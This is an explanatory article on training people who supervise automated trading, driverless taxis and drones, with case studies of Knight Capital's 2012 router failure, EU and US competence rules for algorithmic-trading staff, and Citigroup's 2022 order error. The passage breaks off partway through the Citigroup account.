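# Training people to work with automated trading, transport and drone systems

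## What people who supervise automation have to be able to do

Software now sells large blocks of shares piece by piece, drives taxis through city streets and flies drones along planned routes. People still set these machines' goals, watch them, respond to their prompts, stop them when they go wrong and sometimes do the job by hand. This work is called supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, describe it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, already found such jobs in chemical plants, nuclear power stations, aircraft, ships and urban railways. They noted that the operator's decisions can be very costly, and that good ones depend on taking in a lot of information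 fast.

### The jobs that remain

An operator is anyone whose job is to watch, assist, stop or take over from an automated system. Some operators watch one machine for a whole shift, while others respond only when a machine sends an alert or a request.

A trading program may sell a large shareholding in small pieces over an afternoon while a trader checks the pace and price of the sales against the program's instructions. If the orders stop making sense, the trader presses the kill switch, which cancels the system's outstanding orders at once, but completed trades still stand. Someone then has to work out what the firm has bought and sold, find the fault and decide when the program may run again. This can take far longer than stopping the program.

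When cones block its lane, a driverless taxi may stop and send camera images to a person in an office, who tells it whether it can pass on the left. This is called remote assistance, because the person gives information or advice from a distance while the vehicle continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates. A remote assistant may have seen nothing of the trip before the taxi's request arrives.

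A pilot supervising a drone as it inspects a power line may have to fly it by hand if it loses satellite positioning in gusty wind. This is a takeover, in which a person takes control from the automation, either because the system prompts them to or because they decide to. Taking over without a prompt is harder because the pilot must first notice that something is wrong.

### Bainbridge's argument

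Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of why this work is difficult. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks of operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to replace them with automation. Designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble in operation, but she was more concerned with the tasks that designers leave to operators because they cannot think how to automate them. No one chose these tasks to suit human abilities, so the operator ends up with what she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks".

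Operators mostly monitor, but they occasionally have to take over. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After monitoring automation for long enough, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Because people usually take over after something has gone wrong, they need more skill than usual at a time when they have less.

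Knowledge also fades. People recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom theory could replace this experience, because without practical exercises trainees would probably understand and remember little of it. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not have.

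Someone who runs a process by hand also keeps a mental picture of its current state and what is about to happen. Operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to build up that picture. A person who must respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have time to do this.

According to vigilance research cited by Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log is a weak remedy, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Monitoring is also difficult when a firm installed the computer because it can make decisions faster, and on more factors, than a person can. The operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes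 it and can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

She concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get less practice than those whose systems need help every day. On morale, she noted that managers at one automated plant had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

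Bainbridge reasoned entirely from other people's findings. Nearly thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persisted. Bainbridge's point about manual skill needs qualifying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, concluded that airline pilots who use automation keep their instrument scanning and aircraft control reasonably well. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument, so flying a smooth approach by hand does not show that a pilot would spot a faulty altimeter.

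### Complacency, bias, mode awareness and skill decay

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Someone whose email filter has sorted junk correctly for a year stops opening the junk folder and misses an email from the hospital. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, found that complacency arises when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The word "complacency" is therefore a little unfair, because ignoring a reliable machine can be a reasonable use of limited attention until the machine fails. Researchers have run experiments on whether training reduces the habit.

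People show automation bias when they act on a machine's output, or fail to act because it gave no alert, despite having contrary evidence in view. For example, a driver might follow the navigation system past a "road closed" sign. This differs from complacency, in which the operator has not looked at the evidence.

Mode awareness is knowing what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. It matters because the same button can do different things in different modes. For example, braking on the way into a village puts a car's cruise control on standby, with the motorway speed still in memory. If the driver then presses "resume" in the village, the car accelerates towards motorway speed. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, attributes mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, misunderstanding how it behaves and not predicting what comes next.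 The driver may have forgotten the stored speed, which a clearer dashboard would help with, or he may never have learned what "resume" does and need teaching.

Skill decay is the loss of performance on acquired knowledge and skills after a period without use (Arthur, Naber and colleagues, 2025, *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*). For example, a driver whose car has parked itself for two years finds it hard to park in a tight space. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills with a physical component, estimated that people who didn't use a skill lost half of the improvement they had made in training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, and after about 13 months when measured by speed.

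These figures are averages over very different tasks, and the meta-analysis lists task type, complexity and occasional chances to perform the task as possible influences on the rate of decay. Arthur and colleagues point out that most research on decay has used simple material such as word lists, and that complex skills seem to fade at a different rate. The averages need not contradict what Casner and colleagues found. Pilots who supervise an autopilot still practise part of the skill, because many airlines let them switch the automation off now and then, and standard procedure has them cross-check its work. For planning refresher courses, the safest reading is that a yearly interval may be too long for a skill that depends on accuracy and goes unused in between.

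### The competences, and how to teach and test them

Given the jobs and weaknesses described so far, people who supervise automation need six competences: knowing the system's limits, sustained monitoring, diagnosis, the decision to stop, manual skill and communication. Competence means demonstrated ability to do the job to a set standard, so a certificate of attendance does not prove any of them. Several are formal subjects in US airline flying. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), covers manual flight, managing automated systems and monitoring, and the FAA says airlines must train pilots in these topics.

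Knowing the system's limits means knowing which situations it handles, which it passes to a person and which it may get wrong without warning. Instructors can introduce these limits in a classroom and check the facts with a written examination, but asking trainees to predict what the system will do is a better test. The instructor describes a situation that was not in the course, such as an unfamiliar road layout or an unusual trading order, and asks what the system will do and what it will do after that. Trainees who predict wrongly are not ready, even if they can recite the manual.

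If Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained monitoring is roughly right, training is unlikely to extend it. Within that limit, people can learn what normal looks like at each stage of the work, when the system is about to change mode and which display gives independent evidence. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, recommends teaching monitoring in the classroom and reinforcing the theory in flight training. A fair test of monitoring has to last long enough to be dull and include a fault that the trainee does not expect, which simulators make possible. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate in live operation to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

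Diagnosis is working out what has gone wrong from incomplete signs. Automation can make this harder by compensating for a fault until it no longer can, which hides any trend until late. According to Bainbridge, still pictures of a control panel are enough to train people for some faults that are visible in a steady display, but faults that appear only as changes over time require a moving simulator. Neither method prepares people for faults that nobody has foreseen. For these, an instructor can teach general strategies, set problems that are new to the trainee but known to the instructor, and ask for the reasoning as well as the answer.

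Procedures cannot cover every case. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to human factors engineering, which uses training, procedures and design to control variability in how people work, even though few of these solutions would succeed without that variability. A course that drills one correct response to every event may therefore weaken the judgement people need in rare events.

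To decide when to stop an automated system, an operator needs to know which signs justify stopping before anyone understands the cause, what the stop control does, and what it leaves running. A taxi can pull over, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying. The operator also needs to believe that managers will support a stop that later proves unnecessary, and simulator training can't create that belief. Timed scenarios with ambiguous evidence can test the decision, as long as continuing is the right choice in some of them. How much of the decision should be left to a person depends on how fast failures develop. Bainbridge held that the response must be automatic when failures develop within seconds, and that nobody should build the process if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

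People need manual skills only if their job includes taking over from the automation, so a remote assistant who cannot steer the taxi does not need to practise steering. For those who do take over, Bainbridge's first suggestion was to control the system by hand for a short time in every shift, or to practise on a simulator where that is impossible. A very basic simulator can teach how a process behaves, but training fast, accurate reactions requires a high-fidelity one. Recurrent training, which people repeat at intervals after they qualify, should test whether their manual control stays within set tolerances. ACT ARC also recommends that airlines have procedures for when an automated system disengages unexpectedly or fails to engage, and that instructors know the systems thoroughly.

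Operators have to be able to communicate during handovers, when they call for help and when they exchange information with the machine. They have to know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Bainbridge observed that without this knowledge, the same problems arise as in a human team with no clear division of responsibility. Joint exercises can teach this if they include the colleagues the operator would call on the job. The instructor can test it by pausing the exercise and asking each person separately who or what is in control.

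Practice on the live system, supervised by an experienced operator, exposes trainees to ordinary interruptions and real colleagues that a simulator may leave out. It is a poor way to learn about emergencies, because a reliable system may not have one during the entire apprenticeship.

### Three links between training and a failure

After an accident or a costly error, "inadequate training" can describe quite different faults, and they need different remedies.

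The course may have left out something the operator needed, such as a lesson on a particular mode or practice in shutting the system down. Investigators can look for such gaps in the syllabus and training records, and the remedy is to add the missing content. But no course can teach a property of the system that nobody knows about. In that case, a fairer test is whether the course taught people how to approach unfamiliar faults.

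The operator may have learned the right thing and then lost it or not used it. Skill decay is a plausible explanation if the last practice was long ago, though less so if the operator passed a check last month. If decay is the cause, practising more often may help. The operator may also have learned something in a lecture without it ever becoming part of how they work. Repeating the lecture will then probably do little, and realistic practice is more likely to help.

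A trained person may also have failed because of design, staffing or supervision. A display may have hidden the current mode, a roster may have left one person alone with a quiet screen for hours, or managers may have known that people were skipping checks and let it continue. One way to tell is to imagine another competent, recently trained operator in the same position, with the same information and the same time to act. If that person would probably have failed too, more training is not the main remedy. A related argument, from slides hosted by NASA, is that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, and that designers can reduce the problems by making the system's workings easier to see.

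The same failure can involve more than one link. Suppose an operator working alone is five hours into a night shift and misses a warning light whose meaning nobody taught him. Teaching him what the light meant would not have kept him alert, and a second person with the same training might have seen it but not known what to do.

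## How Knight Capital's staff failed to stop a faulty trading system in 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its automated order router sent the market millions of orders that no customer had asked for. People at the firm noticed within minutes, but the orders kept going out for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

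The most detailed public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. Because the SEC was looking for broken rules, the order covers missing controls in much more detail than what the staff were thinking.

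### The router and the reused flag

Knight's router, SMARS, took in orders from the rest of the firm's trading platform and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. Traders call the incoming order the parent order and the orders sent out to fill it child orders. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, the router might try to buy 400 at one venue and 600 at another. If it gets only 300 of the 600, it sends another child order for the missing 300. The software has to count the shares it has already bought and stop at 1,000.

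SMARS once included a function called Power Peg, which kept such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to an earlier point in the SMARS code and didn't retest Power Peg. The move broke Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete, but nothing switched it on again for seven years.

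The New York Stock Exchange was due to open the Retail Liquidity Program, a new scheme for trading individual investors' orders, on 1 August 2012. The exchange had received approval only a month before, according to Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012), and had made 35 changes to its trading rules that year, which kept trading firms busy updating their systems. Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had previously switched on Power Peg. A "yes" would now switch on the retail code instead, and Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.

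Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers. The retail code handled flagged orders correctly on the other seven, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, and the server sent out child orders in rapid succession regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's order system registered that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

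### How fast the positions grew

Only 212 parent orders went through the faulty code. They led to over 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks, which is nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order. By the end Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 stocks. In the other 74 it was short by about $3.15 billion, meaning that it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them. Dividing the SEC's totals by 45 minutes gives these averages:

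| | Total | Per minute | Per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executions | over 4 million | about 89,000 | about 1,500 |
| Shares traded | over 397 million | about 8.8 million | about 147,000 |
| Unwanted positions, long and short | about $6.65 billion | about $148 million | about $2.5 million |
| Loss | over $460 million | about $10 million | about $170,000 |

The last row is the least exact because the loss depended on the prices at which Knight could sell the shares. Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman write in *Preventing Crashes* that Knight lost the money when it sold the stock back. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the portfolio at a discount. Knight first put the loss at $440 million and later at $461.1 million. Wagner (2012) reported the later figure in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*.

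The averages also don't show that the surge in trading started slowly. The New York Times article *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) compared that morning's volume on the exchange with the previous week's. Trading in all stocks was 12 per cent above average in the first minute and 116 per cent above it in the third. The gap was widest at 9:58, 28 minutes after the open, when volume was six times greater. Stopping the system in the first few minutes would therefore have prevented more of the damage than the averages suggest.

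### What the staff saw and did

Knight had several chances to catch the error before trading opened. No second technician compared the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. John Allspaw, an engineer who writes about failures in large computer systems, asked in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013) why the technician who installed the new code was confident that all eight servers had it. The reason could have been a dashboard, a message from the installation tool or the lack of an error. A technician who trusted a misleading "complete" message would need different training from one who never checked.

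From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 e-mails, about one a minute until the market opened at 9:30. They mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The installation mistake had caused them, so they were a real warning. But Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them afterwards to find the fault.

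Nothing in the SEC's order suggests that reading these e-mails was anyone's job, so automation complacency may not be the right explanation. The e-mails were also poorly worded. Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, so staff might not have recognised the name, and anyone who did might have found the word "disabled" reassuring. Kitchen Soap raises two further questions that the SEC left open: whether Knight's systems had sent such messages before, and whether the recipients trusted them.

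At the open, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in what Knight called the 33 Account. They saw this on PMON, the firm's main tool for monitoring risk, which showed positions only after the trades had happened. PMON gave no automatic alerts and didn't display account limits, so the viewer had to know that the 33 Account had a limit of $2 million. It also ran late and gave inaccurate reports when volumes were heavy.

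Even someone who knew the limit would have had trouble explaining the number on the screen, because the 33 Account temporarily held several kinds of position, including trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an unfilled customer order. Staff had noticed the problem but, according to the SEC, could not quickly work out what the new positions were or where they came from.

Duncan Niederauer, the exchange's chief executive, told investors that the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the open, Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a Wall Street Journal account, based on unnamed sources, that puts the call at about 9:35. According to that account, Knight's traders and supervisors struggled to locate the problem in their systems, and the exchange called several times before deciding to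 shut the firm off. The SEC, however, referred to the moment when Knight stopped sending the orders, so it remains unclear whether Knight or the exchange stopped them.

Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide its staff through a serious incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made matters worse because flagged orders were still arriving, and without the retail code, the flag started Power Peg on those seven servers as it had on the eighth.

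Removing the new code was a mistake, because the fault lay in the one server that did not have it. The mistake was natural, since trouble began on the new software's first morning and going back to the last working version is a standard first step. Kitchen Soap makes the same point. The SEC did not say when the removal took place, so its share of the loss is unknown. A removal shortly before 9:58 would fit the late peak in volume, but that is a guess.

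### What the SEC charged

The charges rest mainly on Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, including those that let customers use their access. These firms must establish, document and maintain risk controls and supervisory procedures. The controls must be "reasonably designed" to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, as well as erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders outside set ranges of price and size. Each firm must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

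The SEC found that Knight fell short on every part of this. SMARS had no adequate check on orders immediately before they reached the market. Knight had no firm-wide capital limit that would automatically block orders, and its procedures for installing code and responding to incidents were inadequate. When Knight reviewed its controls, it mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive had certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. Many of the unintended orders also broke separate rules on short selling.

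The SEC's order includes no finding on how well Knight trained its staff, and it doesn't describe any course, exercise or qualification. The most closely related finding is that the people who reviewed Knight's controls disagreed on whether some written procedures required them to judge the controls or only to confirm that the controls existed. The SEC treated this as a fault in the procedures, although a short briefing for the reviewers might have exposed it.

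Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data from a weekend exercise to produce live price quotes on the Monday morning. Knight fixed that system and added a line to a checklist, but it did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Knight paid the SEC a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of what the incident had cost the firm. The SEC also censured Knight, ordered it not to break the rules again and required it to hire an independent consultant. The consultant had to review Knight's order routers, its incident response, how it developed and installed software, and the automatic link between its capital limits and order entry. Knight had to adopt the consultant's recommendations or agreed alternatives, and the consultant had to certify the result and carry out a second review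 within 180 days. Training was not among the listed review topics, though the review of incident response could have led the consultant to recommend it.

The SEC (2013) announced the same day that this was its first case under the market access rule. By then Knight was no longer independent. It had raised $400 million from investors five days after the incident to stay in business, and in July 2013 it combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

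Allspaw objected to treating the order as an explanation of the accident. He argued that saying Knight lacked a second check only describes something that didn't happen, and doesn't explain why the people involved thought their methods were good enough. He also thought "reasonably designed" was too vague to learn from, since a regulator can apply the phrase after any failure. A reader with the initials JC replied that the SEC had required independent limits between a firm's systems and the market two years before Knight's router ran without them. JC's argument about the limits is stronger, because a firm can foresee that an order router might malfunction. Allspaw's objection is stronger when applied to the staff, because the record contains almost nothing about their reasoning that morning.

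### What training could have changed

Even a competent, recently trained technician might have missed one of the eight servers, because people sometimes skip an item in a repetitive task. The better remedy is to have a second person check the work or a program compare the servers. Training would also not have helped much with the e-mails unless Knight had first made someone responsible for reading them.

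The staff who watched the positions grow could have learned that some combinations of warning signs justify stopping a system before anyone knows the cause. That morning, new software had gone live, an account was filling with positions that no one could explain, and the exchange was calling about strange prices. Wizzard Software's stock, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14. Traders who spoke to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues could forgive Knight for missing the problem in the first minute or so, but not in the half-hour that followed. An instructor could replay mornings like this one with the cause hidden, mix in mornings when heavy trading is genuine, and see when trainees decide to stop the system.

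Knight's staff also needed to rehearse a shutdown, so that they knew who could order it and which control disconnected SMARS from the market. In the drill, they would disconnect the system before changing any code. That sequence would have made removing the new code harmless, and it also works for faults that nobody has foreseen. It is not clear whether Knight had a usable kill switch for SMARS. The SEC found only that the firm had no procedures for halting SMARS when the router itself behaved abnormally. If there was no switch, Knight had to build one before it could train anyone to use it.

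The SEC held that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Allspaw replied that people learn to handle incidents through practice, not from a document, because nobody can write down a diagnosis in advance. Both can be right, since a firm can set written conditions for disconnecting a system, which then gives practised staff time to diagnose the fault.

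Allspaw (2019) contrasted Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which found a fault in its own systems in July 2015 and deliberately halted trading for about three hours. At the time, he and three colleagues praised the halt in a letter to the New York Times, writing that good organisations prepare for such moments with procedures, practice, simulation and training, and with a culture that accepts the loss. The newspaper rejected the letter and ran a piece that, in Allspaw's summary, called the halt unnecessary. The letter contains no evidence about how the exchange had trained its staff, so it doesn't show that training explains why the exchange acted differently from Knight. The episode does show why staff might hesitate to stop a system. People blamed Knight for stopping too late, but they also blamed the exchange for stopping at all, and employees who expect to be blamed for stopping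 will want to be sure that it is necessary before they act.

### What needed automatic limits

Even a well-drilled team would have lost a lot of money. If Knight had cut SMARS off after five minutes, at 9:35, when the exchange reportedly first called, it would already have had about $740 million of unwanted positions, based on the average rate in the table. If the loss grew in step with the positions, it would have been about $50 million. Both figures would probably have been lower, because the positions built up slowly at first. Knight could have survived a loss of that size.

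At the average rate, the faulty orders would have used up the 33 Account's $2 million limit in under a second, before anyone could read the number, let alone decide what to do. Bainbridge's rule that the response must be automatic when a failure develops within seconds clearly applies here.

Knight lacked some ordinary automatic checks. One that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have found millions of child orders for 212 parent orders. A firm-wide capital limit tied to order entry would have stopped the router whatever the cause, even a fault nobody had imagined. Some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups already had a similar safeguard and shut down automatically when they reached a set limit on profit and loss. Knight also had a price check on SMARS orders, but it let through any order priced within 9.5 per cent of the market. The check did not apply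 at all to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as all 212 parent orders had.

Automatic stops also have drawbacks, which industry speakers raised at an SEC meeting on market technology two months after the incident. BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* quotes Lou Steinberg, chief technology officer of the broker TD Ameritrade, as wanting a "human discussion" in some cases before an exchange cuts a firm off, since a sudden cut-off could itself unsettle the market. Other speakers asked for several layers of thresholds and time to explain before the switch operated, according to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the securities industry association SIFMA. They were mainly concerned about switches that an exchange would operate, whereas the market access rule covers limits inside the broker's own systems, where the firm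 can choose thresholds that fit its business.

A discussion also helps only if someone at the firm can explain what is happening. The exchange called Knight on 1 August, but Knight's staff were still trying to find out for much of the next half-hour. A workable arrangement would let people talk while trading is unusual but within the firm's limits, and make the software stop sending orders once trading reaches those limits. Staff would then have to judge when it is safe to restart, a decision that can wait until they have diagnosed the problem. Separate rules cover kill switches and the qualifications of the people who run trading algorithms.

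## Competence rules for algorithmic trading staff, and Citigroup's 2022 error

The market access rule that Knight Capital broke in 2012 governs a broker's controls and procedures. The European Union also regulates the people who work with trading algorithms, which are programs that decide details such as an order's timing, price or size with little or no human involvement. The rules on staff are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6 ("regulatory technical standard 6").

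RTS 6 has applied since 3 January 2018, together with MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading in financial markets. According to *Some professional insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply*, these were the first EU-wide rules on how firms that trade by algorithm must organise themselves. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK financial markets, publishes it in its handbook as *MiFID RTS 6*. UK regulators can amend it, so its details may differ from the EU's.

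### What RTS 6 requires of staff

A firm must employ enough people with the skills to manage its trading systems and algorithms. These staff need sufficient technical knowledge of the systems, how to monitor and test them, the trading strategies the firm runs through them and the firm's legal obligations. The firm must specify the skills it needs, and it can hire people who have them or train people after hiring. Either way, it must keep their skills up to date through continuous training and evaluate them regularly.

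The training has to suit each person's experience and responsibilities. Everyone involved in submitting orders must receive training on the order systems and on market abuse, such as manipulating prices or trading on inside information. A trader who enters orders on a particular screen should therefore have been trained on it.

RTS 6 sets separate requirements for compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules. They need at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and they must stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. People responsible for risk and compliance also need the skills to follow up automatic alerts, which a course can teach. They must have enough authority to challenge the traders when an algorithm disrupts the market, and only senior managers can give them that authority.

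Every firm must have a kill switch that covers every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, so that staff can cancel the right ones. Compliance staff need either direct access to the switch or contact at all times with someone who has it.

The firm's plans for disruptions must include a policy on using the switch, arrangements for shutting down an algorithm, and staff training on how the plans work. The firm must test the plans every year. These requirements are the closest RTS 6 comes to requiring a shutdown drill, though a firm could probably meet the training duty with a presentation.

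RTS 6 sets no syllabus, minimum hours, pass mark or interval between courses. Each firm defines competence and judges its own staff. That makes some sense, because a bank with hundreds of algorithms and a ten-person trading firm need different skills, but a weak firm can set a low standard and meet it. The main check is a yearly self-assessment. Internal auditors, if the firm has any, examine it, and senior managers approve it.

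The UK adds a check on individuals. The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) explains that algorithmic trading is a "certification function", which covers staff who approve the release of an algorithm or a significant change to one, or who monitor algorithms in use. These staff don't sit a public examination, but their firm has to certify that they are fit for the job.

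### The US examination for algorithm developers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, requires some employees who work on trading algorithms to register as securities traders, which means passing the Series 57 examination. The rule covers those who are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, and those who supervise or direct that work from day to day. FINRA announced the requirement in Regulatory Notice 16-21 (2016), and it took effect in January 2017.

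A lead developer who turns a head trader's aims into a program has to register, but a junior programmer who writes code under that developer's direction does not. FINRA also excluded systems that only send whole orders to a market, but a router like Knight's, which split orders, would probably count as an algorithm.

The Series 57 exam mainly tests knowledge of market rules. Of its 50 scored questions, 41 are about trading activities and nine are about record-keeping, trade reporting and settlement. Candidates must also pass a general exam on the securities industry. They do not have to read code, test a program or shut down a faulty one.

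FINRA wanted each firm that uses an algorithm to have someone who understands both the trading strategy and the software well enough to judge whether the result will comply with the rules. Its examination covers the rules, and it leaves the firm to judge the technical side. RTS 6 applies to more people, including those who monitor algorithms and those who check on the traders, but it does not require them to pass an external examination.

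### What the FCA found in 2018 and 2025

The FCA based its 2018 report on reviews it carried out before RTS 6 took effect. It interviewed traders, researchers, software developers, risk and compliance staff, and senior managers. At most smaller firms that focused on algorithmic trading, compliance staff took part in developing and testing algorithms from start to finish, but they did not always know enough to ask the right questions. Larger firms with more complex businesses did not always involve compliance staff fully.

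The FCA also found that some senior managers knew too little about their firms' algorithms, particularly at firms that did not specialise in algorithmic trading. Some risk teams could not show that they knew enough to challenge the traders, often at small firms where risk staff also had other roles. The FCA told firms to give algorithm developers suitable training on market abuse.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered a mix of ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest RTS 6 self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents to check whether the firm had covered every part of the rules and had evidence for its conclusions. It then requested data and met the firms to examine particular areas more closely.

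The self-assessments had improved since 2018, and most firms understood the requirements better. In the best firms, compliance staff had very strong technical knowledge and, before an algorithm was released, questioned developers about how it would behave in the market. Many firms continuously trained staff on their policy for material changes, which helps staff recognise when a change to an algorithm needs a new review. Some firms brought in external auditors, who often recommended improvements that the firms then tracked.

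Some firms, however, left parts of RTS 6, including compliance training, out of their self-assessments. Such a firm may still train its staff, but it has not checked whether the training meets the rules. The FCA also found that some compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge trading effectively. Some compliance staff poorly understood their firm's risk controls because they had little part in overseeing them. In some firms, the list of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them, which makes it hard to know whom to train.

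In both reviews, seven years apart, the FCA found compliance staff who could not properly question traders. This does not show that nothing changed, because the 2018 review covered a wider range of firms, including banks and investment managers. The FCA also wrote "some firms" without giving numbers, so the problem could have affected two of the ten firms or six. It mostly read documents and held meetings, and did not report putting staff through a simulated failure, which would have better shown whether they could do the job.

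### Citigroup's order for $444 billion of shares

Citigroup's London broker, Citigroup Global Markets Limited, was already subject to RTS 6 when one of its traders made a very large mistake on 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday. The main accounts are the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. Citigroup settled with both regulators.

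That morning Citigroup received a request to sell futures on a world share index. The trade would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, so a trader set out to sell a $58 million basket of European shares as a partial hedge. A basket is a single instruction covering many different shares. A tool the trader could have used to build the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into the order system, PTE.

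PTE had one field for the value of a basket and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. One unit of the index was worth about $7,700, so the basket, which contained 349 orders in 13 countries, came to $444 billion.

The trader then checked the size of the basket in a field that normally multiplied the number of units by the price of the index. The price feed was down and PTE had substituted a price of minus one, so the field showed minus 58 million. This looked right to someone selling $58 million of shares. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader looked only at this one.

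At 8:56 a pop-up window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were for hard blocks, limits that a trader cannot override, and the rest were for soft blocks, which a trader can override. The trader could either override the soft warnings or cancel everything. The trader overrode them without reading the whole list, which PTE allowed.

Reading all the warnings would have meant scrolling through about 40 screens. The most useful warning should have been the soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million. According to the PRA, it was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price it showed only that the system could not find the basket's value.

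The hard blocks stopped 58 of the orders. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final window that showed the value of the rest as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale.

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in PTE | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the next system, CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
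| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was designed to spread a large sale over the day in line with the usual trading volume, so it did not offer all $189 billion at once. It still sold an average of about $100 million of shares a minute, nearly twice the value of the whole basket the trader had intended to sell. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes. The FCA wrote that the sales "coincided" with the fall and did not say how much of it they had caused. Citigroup lost $48 million.

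### Who was watching

The Citigroup desk that monitored algorithmic orders from the bank's own traders was understaffed, and one post had been vacant for a year despite attempts to fill it. Its staff were on scheduled leave. At 8:48, eight minutes before the pop-up, they handed their work to the Electronic Execution desk, which normally watched orders from outside clients and did not usually monitor suspended orders from internal desks.

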